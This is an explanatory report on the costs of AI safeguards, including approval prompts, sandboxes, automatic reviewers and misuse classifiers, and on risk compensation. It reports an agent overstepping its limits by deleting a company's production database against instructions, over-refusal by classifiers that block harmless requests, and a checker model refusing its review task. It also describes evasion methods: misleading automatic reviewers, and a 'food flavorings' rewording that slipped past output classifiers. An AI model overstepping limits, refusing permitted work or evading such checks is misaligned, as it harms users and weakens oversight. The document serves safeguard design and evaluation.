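# The cost of AI safeguards and risk compensation in deployment decisions

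## What safety layers are and who decides to use them

An AI safeguard, or safety layer, is any part of an AI system whose purpose is to prevent harm. Developers build some layers into the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests. Other layers surround the model as filters, enforced boundaries or requests for a person's consent. Every layer uses computing power, causes delay, blocks work or takes up people's attention, and those who put AI to use decide how much of this to accept. Once a layer is in place, they may also decide to take risks they would otherwise have avoided, which researchers call risk compensation.

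When a programmer asked Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, to fix a failing test, the agent used to stop for approval three times: before it ran the tests, before it edited the source file, and before it ran the tests again (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). Each stop is easy to defend, but they add up over a long task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one of them called reading and approving each by hand exhausting. This leads to what is usually called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 account of the company's Claude-based coding agent, uses the term to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

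The programmer has three ways to avoid approving each action by hand. One is a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files and networks the agent can reach and lets it work within them without asking. Another is an automatic checker, a second AI model that examines each proposed action and either allows or blocks it. The third is to switch the checks off. Kiro has a setting for this named trust-all-tools, and Claude Code has a flag named dangerously-skip-permissions.

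All three options have drawbacks. A sandbox must be reconfigured whenever the work requires something new, and a task that depends on the network may not run inside it at all. A checker makes mistakes and adds the expense of running its model. Working without checks requires no setup or extra spending, but the agent may delete the wrong thing.

### Agents and permissions

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) found no consensus on the definition of an AI agent when it drew up guidance for companies. Its working description, in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is a system that plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) emphasises tools, describing an agent as a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text, combined with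 ordinary software that lets it run other programs. While a chatbot without tools can only write, an agent can delete a file, send an email or make a payment.

A permission is what an agent may do without asking. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely a human is involved. An agent that can only read a database but runs all night unattended has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. Letting it rewrite the database would enlarge its action-space, and making it wait for a human at every step would reduce its autonomy.

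Coding agents bundle permissions into modes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A looser mode automatically approves edits inside the project folder, and the loosest skips nearly all approval prompts. Operators can also write rules that allow particular commands, forbid them, or always require approval for them.

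Such rules can allow much more than they appear to. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent, had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". A Python program can do almost anything the user's account can do, so this rule places almost no limit on the agent.

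### The main kinds of safety layer

Refusal training works inside the model. The developer shows the model harmful requests during training and rewards it for declining them, until declining becomes its usual response. Nothing outside the model enforces this, and written instructions that tell an agent what to avoid have the same weakness. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), it did so despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. For higher-risk actions, IMDA advises removing the tool or making it read-only instead of telling the agent not to use it.

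Classifiers are models that sort text or actions into acceptable and suspect. Claude Code runs one over web pages, files and other material before the agent reads them, to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in that material. When the classifier flags a passage, the system still passes it to the agent, but attaches a warning. Output classifiers check what the model has produced before it reaches the user or takes effect. Classifiers can catch harms that no fixed rule describes well, but they are models themselves, and Michael and Roesner point out that attackers who adapt to them can get past them.

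The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, so they don't depend on anyone's judgment at the moment of action. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a default mode for Codex in which the agent can read files, make edits and run routine commands in its workspace, and must ask before going further. Stronger sandboxes put the whole agent in a container or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

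A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it, and some sandboxes cover less than the name suggests. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, the text commands that a programmer would type into a terminal, but the agent's file-editing tools and its connections to outside services run outside it. Anthropic also warns in its documentation on isolation that an agent with network access can still leak whatever it can read, and one with write access to a project can still damage the project's code.

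An approval prompt lets a person allow or deny a single action before it runs. This is in principle the most flexible layer, because the person knows what they wanted, but it depends on whether they read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of these requests. IMDA would reserve human approval for the points where it matters most, such as permanent deletions, payments and edits to sensitive data.

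Automatic review puts a model in that person's place. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no on each action that the standing rules have not already cleared, and it leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reasons at length before making the final decision. The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot sway the decision. In Codex, a separate agent reviews requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and actions inside the sandbox run without review. Kiro's reviewer can let an action run, block it, or ask the user when it cannot decide. OpenAI's testers found cases in which they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not present this kind of review as a guarantee.

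These layers do different jobs, and a deployer can combine them. Approval prompts and automatic review determine whether an action runs, while a sandbox limits what that action can affect. If a reviewer wrongly approves a command that deletes files, a sandbox can still confine the loss to one folder.

### Who decides, and who bears the harm

IMDA divides the industry into six kinds of actor, from model developers, through providers of platforms, tools and applications, to deployers and end users. Three parties matter most in the choice of safeguards. The developer trains and releases the model, and for Claude Code and Codex also builds the agent around it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and chooses its safeguards. The operator is the person who runs the agent and sets its permissions. One party can hold several of these roles. OpenAI develops Codex and deploys it to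 its own staff, and a freelancer running an agent on a laptop is both deployer and operator.

Developers control refusal training, which settings exist, and which setting a new user starts with. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began starting new sessions on several of its paid plans in auto mode, and recent versions do the same for interactive sessions on nearly every kind of account. In most cases, a programmer who installs the tool today and changes nothing gets automatic review instead of approval prompts.

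The developer also limits the operator's choices by deciding which controls to offer. Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, gave users no way to set permissions for that browser. In the Claude chatbot, the "Needs approval" setting sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user. The user could turn this off only by blocking the tool or always allowing it. An operator who believed they were approving everything was mistaken and had no easy way to find out. Either behaviour may have changed since then.

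Deployers can limit the options further. Administrators can set the mode Claude Code starts in across an organisation, disable auto mode, or require the built-in sandbox. Containers are harder to impose, because Claude Code will run without one unless the organisation uses other software to stop it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes rules for the company's own staff that require Codex to stay in a sandbox and to get approval before contacting unfamiliar internet domains.

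The operator decides whatever the other two leave open. In Claude Code, for example, the operator can change the mode mid-session with a keyboard shortcut. There are good reasons to keep some of this freedom. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule will frustrate a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and it still lets the agent send the details of a traveller who never wants to share them.

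IMDA's guidance holds deployers accountable for what their agents do and advises them to set out their suppliers' obligations in contracts. The harm can extend well beyond these parties. In the PocketOS case, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, an agent working on a task in a test environment used an access token with very broad powers to delete a storage volume and its backups at Railway, the company's hosting provider. This harmed PocketOS and the car-rental businesses that relied on its software, until Railway helped to recover the data. Those businesses had presumably chosen neither the agent nor its permissions. An operator who loosens a safeguard saves their own time but puts other people's data at risk, so operators who consider only their own interests will tend to undervalue the safeguard.

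### Two linked questions

How does the cost of safeguards affect which ones people use? Does using a safeguard lead people to take more risk? Even if it does, they may still end up safer than they were without it. We therefore need separate evidence on whether people take more risk and whether that risk cancels out the safety gained.

The tired programmer's case falls under the first question. Trębacz and colleagues report that approval prompts led some Codex users to switch to full access, some to write rules that were far too broad, and some to approve commands they did not understand. The safeguard was strict on paper, but it gave no protection to users who had turned it off and very little to those who approved commands without understanding them.

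Less burdensome safeguards quickly raise the question of risk compensation, because developers offer them partly as a way to do more. Anthropic says auto mode makes it practical to leave a model running for hours on a large task. Trębacz and colleagues say automatic review expands what Codex can do without human intervention. More unattended work increases exposure, because the agent takes more actions and their effects reach further. If a checker stops half of an agent's dangerous actions, but the reassured operator lets the agent attempt twice as many, the same number get through as before.

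There are signs that operators do reason this way. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey, and 82.2% of the 107 practitioners who answered its questions on permissions said they were more likely to grant one when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did. It makes sense to allow an agent more inside a sandbox, because the sandbox reduces what a mistake can destroy. The danger is allowing more than the sandbox covers, as an operator might do after mistakenly assuming that Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines the whole agent.

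What a safeguard achieves also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who were running with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who was reading every prompt carefully. The size of each group depends largely on how tiresome the prompts had been.

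## What safeguards cost in computing and delay

A deployer that replaces approval prompts with automatic review saves its staff's attention but uses more computing and adds delay. Safety overhead consists of the extra computing, delay, blocked legitimate work and demands on human attention that safeguards create while a system is in use. Computing and delay are the easiest of these to measure, because a developer can run the same system with and without a safeguard and compare the bills and waiting times.

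The alignment tax is an older and broader term for any additional burden of making an AI system behave as intended. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided it into three kinds. A performance tax is the ability a model loses when its developer makes it safer. A development tax is the labour, computing and paid human feedback used for safety work. Leike roughly guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was 5% to 20% of the cost of developing its predecessor, GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to make a newly trained model safe enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three months by the time Leike wrote.

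Leike proposed measuring the performance tax in computing. If a safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its less safe counterpart, it needs twice the computing, and the tax is 100%. Measured this way, the performance tax recurs as the model is used and overlaps with safety overhead, which is added to every request, whereas development and time to deployment are incurred once per model. Developers can reduce the performance tax by applying safety training more strongly in some contexts than in others. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, small add-on modules that make this adjustment cut the tax by 8 percentage points compared with standard safety training.

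### How a check adds computing and delay

When checks run in series, their delays add up. If a command has to pass a one-second check and then a two-second check, the agent waits three seconds. If both checks run in parallel, it waits two seconds, but the checks use the same amount of computing.

A check can also run in parallel with the work it is checking. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that uses reasoning to judge content against a written policy. OpenAI sometimes runs it asynchronously, so the user gets a quick response and the company can still step in if the review finds something unsafe. This works for a conversation that can be cut short but would not work for deleting a database, so coding agents wait for the verdict. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, each check sends part of the session's transcript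 along with the proposed action and adds a round trip before the action runs.

Chatbots usually show text while the model is still writing it. Checking the whole answer first would remove that benefit, and a user would wait at least 30 seconds to see any of a reply that took 30 seconds to write. Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained a classifier that avoids this wait (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. However, the system cannot take back what the user has already read. During testing, a software error let some participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

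A safeguard with a short typical delay can still cause some long waits. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox, shows an AI model what the command did, and undoes the changes if the model blocks it. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 6.4 seconds. When the model judged without that evidence, the median was 3.3 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 11.4 seconds. A programmer watching the screen will notice the slow approvals, but only the total delay matters for an agent that works overnight.

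### Checking in two stages

Careful checks are expensive and most requests are harmless, so developers often put a cheap check in front. The cheap check looks at everything and escalates whatever seems suspicious to the expensive one:

average cost = cost of stage 1 + (share escalated × cost of stage 2)

Suppose a fast filter costs $0.20 per thousand actions and a reviewer that reasons at length costs $4. If the filter checks every action and escalates 10% to the reviewer, the total is $0.20 plus 10% of $4, or $0.60 per thousand, which is 85% less than reviewing every action at length. If it escalates half, the total rises to $2.20. At 95% the saving disappears, and above that, using the filter costs more than sending every action straight to the reviewer.

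The same formula works for delay. If the filter takes 0.3 seconds and the reviewer takes 6 seconds, the average wait at 10% escalation is 0.9 seconds, but nine in ten actions wait 0.3 seconds and the rest wait 6.3.

In a two-stage check, a reviewer examines only the actions that a filter flags. Flagging a harmless action leads only to a second check, so designers can set the filter to flag generously. But if the filter passes a dangerous action, the reviewer never sees it and can't correct the mistake. The reviewer can also clear dangerous actions that the filter rightly flagged, so the two stages together miss at least as many as the filter does alone.

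### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode applies this idea to an agent's actions, and Anthropic published error rates for each stage in March 2026. Most actions never reach the classifier. If a user asks Claude Code to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), the agent may begin by searching the project's files. That search falls into the first tier, which covers a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything and anything the user's own rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any program run, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python".

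If the agent then edits a file inside the project folder, the edit is in the second tier and also runs without a check, since the user can review and reverse it with version control. The third tier covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the folder. In a case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent given the same request found branches on a remote server whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, that command goes to the classifier.

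The fast filter answers with a single token, which limits the computing and delay it adds. If it flags the command, the reasoning stage receives the same text with only the final instruction changed. The system can therefore reuse almost all of the processing from the first pass, and the second stage adds little beyond the reasoning itself. Anthropic's servers have since begun reviewing actions as part of the requests that a session already makes, instead of through separate requests to a classifier.

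Anthropic tested the filter on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. By itself, the filter would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate to 0.4%, which can still add up over a long session, but it also raised the miss rate. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, the filter missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

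Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage would prevent about 800 wrongful blocks and let through about one more dangerous action. Many operators would accept that for ordinary coding, but probably not on a system where one mistake could be ruinous. The 17% is also uncertain because it represents about nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

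More computing might not fix these errors. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

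### The falling cost of misuse classifiers

Other classifiers guard against users who seek help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, often through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusal training. Sharma and colleagues' system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

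Sharma and colleagues considered this overhead practical. A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the same company, wrote that it had limited how widely the system could be deployed. Attackers could also get past the older design by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", because a classifier that saw only the output would find nothing wrong. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request behind it. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it took 50% more computing power to run.

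They then reduced the compute needed for the check in two steps. The first was a two-stage design in which the filter used about a third as much compute as the main classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the filter's compute is one unit, the formula gives a total of 1 + (10% × 3) = 1.3 units. The filter accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Because so little traffic reached the main classifier, further savings had to come from a filter that used less compute.

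Cunningham and colleagues screen for harmful text using activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes to represent the text so far as it reads and writes. Normally the system uses these numbers once and discards them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability that the text is harmful. The researchers calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. In their final system, a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

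| Design | Cost relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to computing when it guards Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the same classifier adds proportionally less computing to a larger model. Anthropic also reports that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest that the new architecture explains little of this drop, since their version of the older design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%,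 and adding the probe raised refusals slightly above the level of the two-stage check. The clear gains are reduced computing and greater resistance to attack. In an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about cost in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that monitoring every conversation with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost of the service. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor and made about as few errors overall. The probe they chose for further study wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, compared with 0.3% for the monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A combined system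 used the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and consulted Flash otherwise. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. The work informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

Some kinds of checking still take more computing. The probes and classifiers cover narrow subjects, and their developers trained them in advance on many examples. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner can apply a newly written policy without retraining, but it has to reason about each case. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what to review in areas such as biology and self-harm. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some of its 2025 launches. OpenAI tends to begin a launch with stricter policies and heavier checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

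### Concentrating the cost on dangerous tasks

A deployer might be able to afford very expensive safeguards if cheap checks can decide which tasks need them. Suppose one task in a thousand could cause a catastrophe, and handling such a task safely costs a hundred times as much as usual, perhaps because several specially vetted models work on it and check one another. Using these safeguards only on the dangerous tasks adds 99 × 0.1%, or about 10%, to the total bill, whereas using them on every task would multiply it by a hundred. The common objection that a company with costly safeguards will lose business to competitors without them assumes that the company applies them to everything.

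The calculation depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance, and even a low rate of false alarms raises the cost sharply. If a filter catches every dangerous task but also flags 0.4% of the harmless ones, which is auto mode's rate after both its stages, about five tasks in a thousand get the hundredfold treatment and the extra cost is about 50%. At the 8.5% rate of auto mode's fast filter, it would be about 850%. When dangerous tasks are this rare, most of the extra cost comes from false alarms. Misses make the system look cheaper, but only because dangerous tasks go through with no special care.

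Recognition works best when the danger lies in the subject matter and the developer can describe it beforehand. Detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, and Cunningham and colleagues' system finds such material while refusing very little else. Unfamiliar kinds of input are harder to recognize. A standard type of probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks buried in very long ones. A redesigned probe missed only 3% of those, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. The researchers deliberately accepted some of these misses when they set the threshold, because they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses.

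An agent's commands present a different difficulty because their wording may not reveal the danger. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. It deletes only temporary files in one workspace, but in another, where the project's build instructions are different, it deletes the source code and the project's history. On tasks with harm hidden in this way, between 35% and 94% of runs ended in harm under six existing systems, compared with 7.8% under Caper, which checks what the command actually did. Caper also blocked only 1% of harmless commands that looked the same. The danger can therefore be detected before it does damage, but only by running every command in a sandbox first. The sandbox also has to be cut off from the network, because Caper cannot undo anything that has left the sandbox.

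In other cases, whether an action is dangerous depends on what the user meant. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on routine tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised in the test, and did not block them significantly more often than permitted ones. Stronger models did not help Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut wrongly approved actions from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because it refused to do the second-stage review, which Claude Code treats as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

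The test itself partly explains these miss rates. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that no checker could have known, because it appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. One such rule was that the user could delete only their own files. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of the limits to each request, the three products missed 8–26% of the same actions, down from 67–92%, and also blocked fewer permitted actions. In a separate comparison across nine models, information about the files and jobs involved helped little by itself, but it cut misses from 9% to 1% once the limits were explicit. Stating the limits takes hardly any computing, but someone has to know them and remember to write them down.

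Some operators avoid the guesswork by sorting actions according to what they affect. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each step himself when he works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before the agent posts comments on colleagues' code. This limits time-consuming human review to the work where they expect a mistake to matter most. Sorting by task would have helped PocketOS less. Its agent was working in a test environment, so the job would have been classed as safe, but the agent found a token that let it delete the live database. To catch the deletion, a checker would have had to examine that action itself and know what the token could access.

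## What false refusals and approval prompts cost users

A false refusal occurs when a safeguard, such as refusal training or a classifier, blocks a harmless request. The user then has to rephrase the request, find another tool or give up, and none of that appears on the developer's computing bill. Approval prompts also take up users' time on every action they cover, even when nothing is wrong.

Whether a refusal counts as false depends on what the developer intends to block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released to the public that September, defines false positives as uses the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic intends its cybersecurity classifier to block searches for security flaws in compiled programs because attackers do this more often than defenders, although it accepts that some people have innocent reasons. If the classifier blocks a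 researcher from checking a client's compiled program with the client's permission, Anthropic counts that as a correct block, even though the researcher loses as much time as if it had been a mistake.

### Measuring false refusals

One way to measure false refusals is to give a model harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and count how many it declines. An older set of such requests, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts. According to My Weird Prompts' *When Your AI Says No to Everything*, the researchers had an AI model rewrite each toxic request in a collection into five harmless ones that still sounded risky, then used three other models to filter the results. Claude 2.1, a model from 2023, refused 73% of the harmless prompts. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89,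 where 1 would mean identical rankings.

False refusals are now much rarer. Anthropic's current test for them covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The company runs it on the model alone, through its developer API, and on claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, where the model also receives standing safety instructions. A parallel test uses harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
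|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The standing instructions made every model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. For Fable 5.1 this looks like a good tradeoff, since safe handling rose by almost five percentage points and false refusals by a third of a point. Better models can improve on both measures. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 handled slightly more harmful requests safely than Sonnet 5 did and wrongly refused about a fifth as many harmless ones. Not every release improves on both. In cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

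Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers it adds in production, so the 0% for Fable 5.1 covers only the model's own refusals. A classifier may still block a request that the model would have answered.

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure includes justified blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false block. Separating false blocks from justified ones requires judging each request. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them the new safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better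 at hacking. The measurement depends on the grading model's accuracy, because if the grader misclassifies an attack as defensive work, a correct block will count as a false one.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a simpler check that outsiders can run. They send Fable 5 ordinary academic questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for AI models, and use the older Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. If Opus answers a question that Fable refuses, Fable's extra classifier is the likely cause. The measured false-refusal rate can go out of date quickly because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

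It did so within two months of the launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same percentage for Fable 5.1 in September. Both figures probably describe the same improvement, since Fable 5.1 launched with Fable 5's biological safeguards. Neither measures how many harmless questions the classifier still blocks. Fable 5.2, which followed in November, also has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

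An average can also hide how unevenly blocks fall on users. If 5% of sessions are blocked, every user might be blocked once in twenty sessions, or one user in twenty might be blocked every time. Mike Famulare, who models the spread of disease at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, was close to the second case. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a news report from the month of the launch, quotes his complaint that the classifier fired on the first turn of essentially every session on his account. In one of those sessions he had typed only "hello!". People who work on disease or computer security are more likely than most to be in his position.

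### How small error rates add up

An agent may need permission for hundreds of actions in one task, so an error rate that would hardly trouble a chatbot user can matter a great deal. If a checker wrongly blocks a share f of harmless actions, each one gets through with probability 1 − f, and n of them all get through with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one false block is therefore:

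1 − (1 − f)^n

At auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false block is about 8% over 20 checked actions, 33% over 100, 50% over 173 and 87% over 500. With the fast filter alone, which has a rate of 8.5%, a false block would be more likely than not within ten actions.

The formula also helps compare rates per session with rates per request. If a typical Fable 5 session contained 20 requests, a trigger in 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. A rate per session looks worse than a rate per request for the same system, and the difference grows as sessions get longer.

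This assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. A checker that misunderstands one project's setup may block the same harmless command repeatedly. Errors are then concentrated in fewer sessions, so more sessions have no false blocks and the affected ones have several. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Gusto's auto mode sessions included at least one block. If every block were false and independent, the 0.4% rate would imply about 26 checked actions per session. Some blocks were presumably correct, so false ones probably affected fewer than 10% of sessions.

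### What happens after a block

The same rate of false blocks can be a minor nuisance or a serious problem, depending on what the system does after a block. In auto mode, a blocked agent receives an instruction to find a safer way to do the job and not to work around the block. Anthropic says a false block therefore usually leads to a single retry. A task with 100 checked actions has an average of 0.4 false blocks, so if a retry takes 20 seconds, the task loses 8 seconds on average. If each block ended the session instead, a third of such tasks would never finish, and an operator who had left one running overnight wouldn't find out until morning.

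After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode stops retrying and goes back to asking the user for approval. When the agent runs without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so Claude Code ends the process. Three independent false blocks in a row would be extremely rare at a false-block rate of 0.4%, so a run that reaches this limit probably involves a repeated misunderstanding or an agent that is overreaching. But a harmless run would reach the limit of twenty after about 5,000 checked actions on average, so that limit could end a very long unattended job even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

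Fable's safeguards usually pass a flagged request to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's view that this is a far better experience than an outright refusal. That is surely true for many requests, but the user still gets a weaker answer. Famulare called the switch silent, and a user who doesn't notice it may blame Fable for Opus's mistakes.

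A benchmark gives some idea of the loss. Anthropic offers vetted users the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 technical tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that the tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and that none is about cybersecurity. Anthropic nevertheless attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened on some of the tasks. The safeguards thus lowered Fable's score by about 8% on work they were never meant to affect. The estimate is imprecise because each score has a standard error of about two points, and Anthropic ran the test with an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards. The loss also comes entirely from the tasks where the safeguards intervened, so a user with one of those tasks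 could lose far more than the average of five points suggests.

### Approval prompts and attention

An approval prompt stops the agent even when the agent is right. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said it defeats the point of working faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic estimates that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At ten seconds each, 200 decisions would take 33 minutes, not counting the time needed to get back to other work. The agent also waits whenever the person is away from the screen.

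Users approve nearly every action they are asked about. In March 2026 Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in Claude Code, and in August it reported 97%. The rate may have risen because users became less careful or because the agents started proposing better actions. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 99% of actions if 99% were harmless, so a high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

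When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task and asks for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, more often than they reject individual commands. They are evidently willing to push back when a question engages them. But a plan is also easier to disagree with. A user may reject one because it solves the wrong problem or because they have thought of something better, whereas a command to run the tests leaves little to argue about. The difference in rejection rates is consistent with people clicking through prompts without reading them, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

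In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 47.7% said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, an example of habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring. The researchers think the true share is probably higher because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another said there was no way to go through them all.

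People check some requests more carefully than others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Saving attention for these requests makes sense only if people can reliably spot them. That requires reading enough of each prompt to notice that it is unusual, and habituation makes this less likely. Even careful reading may not be enough. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

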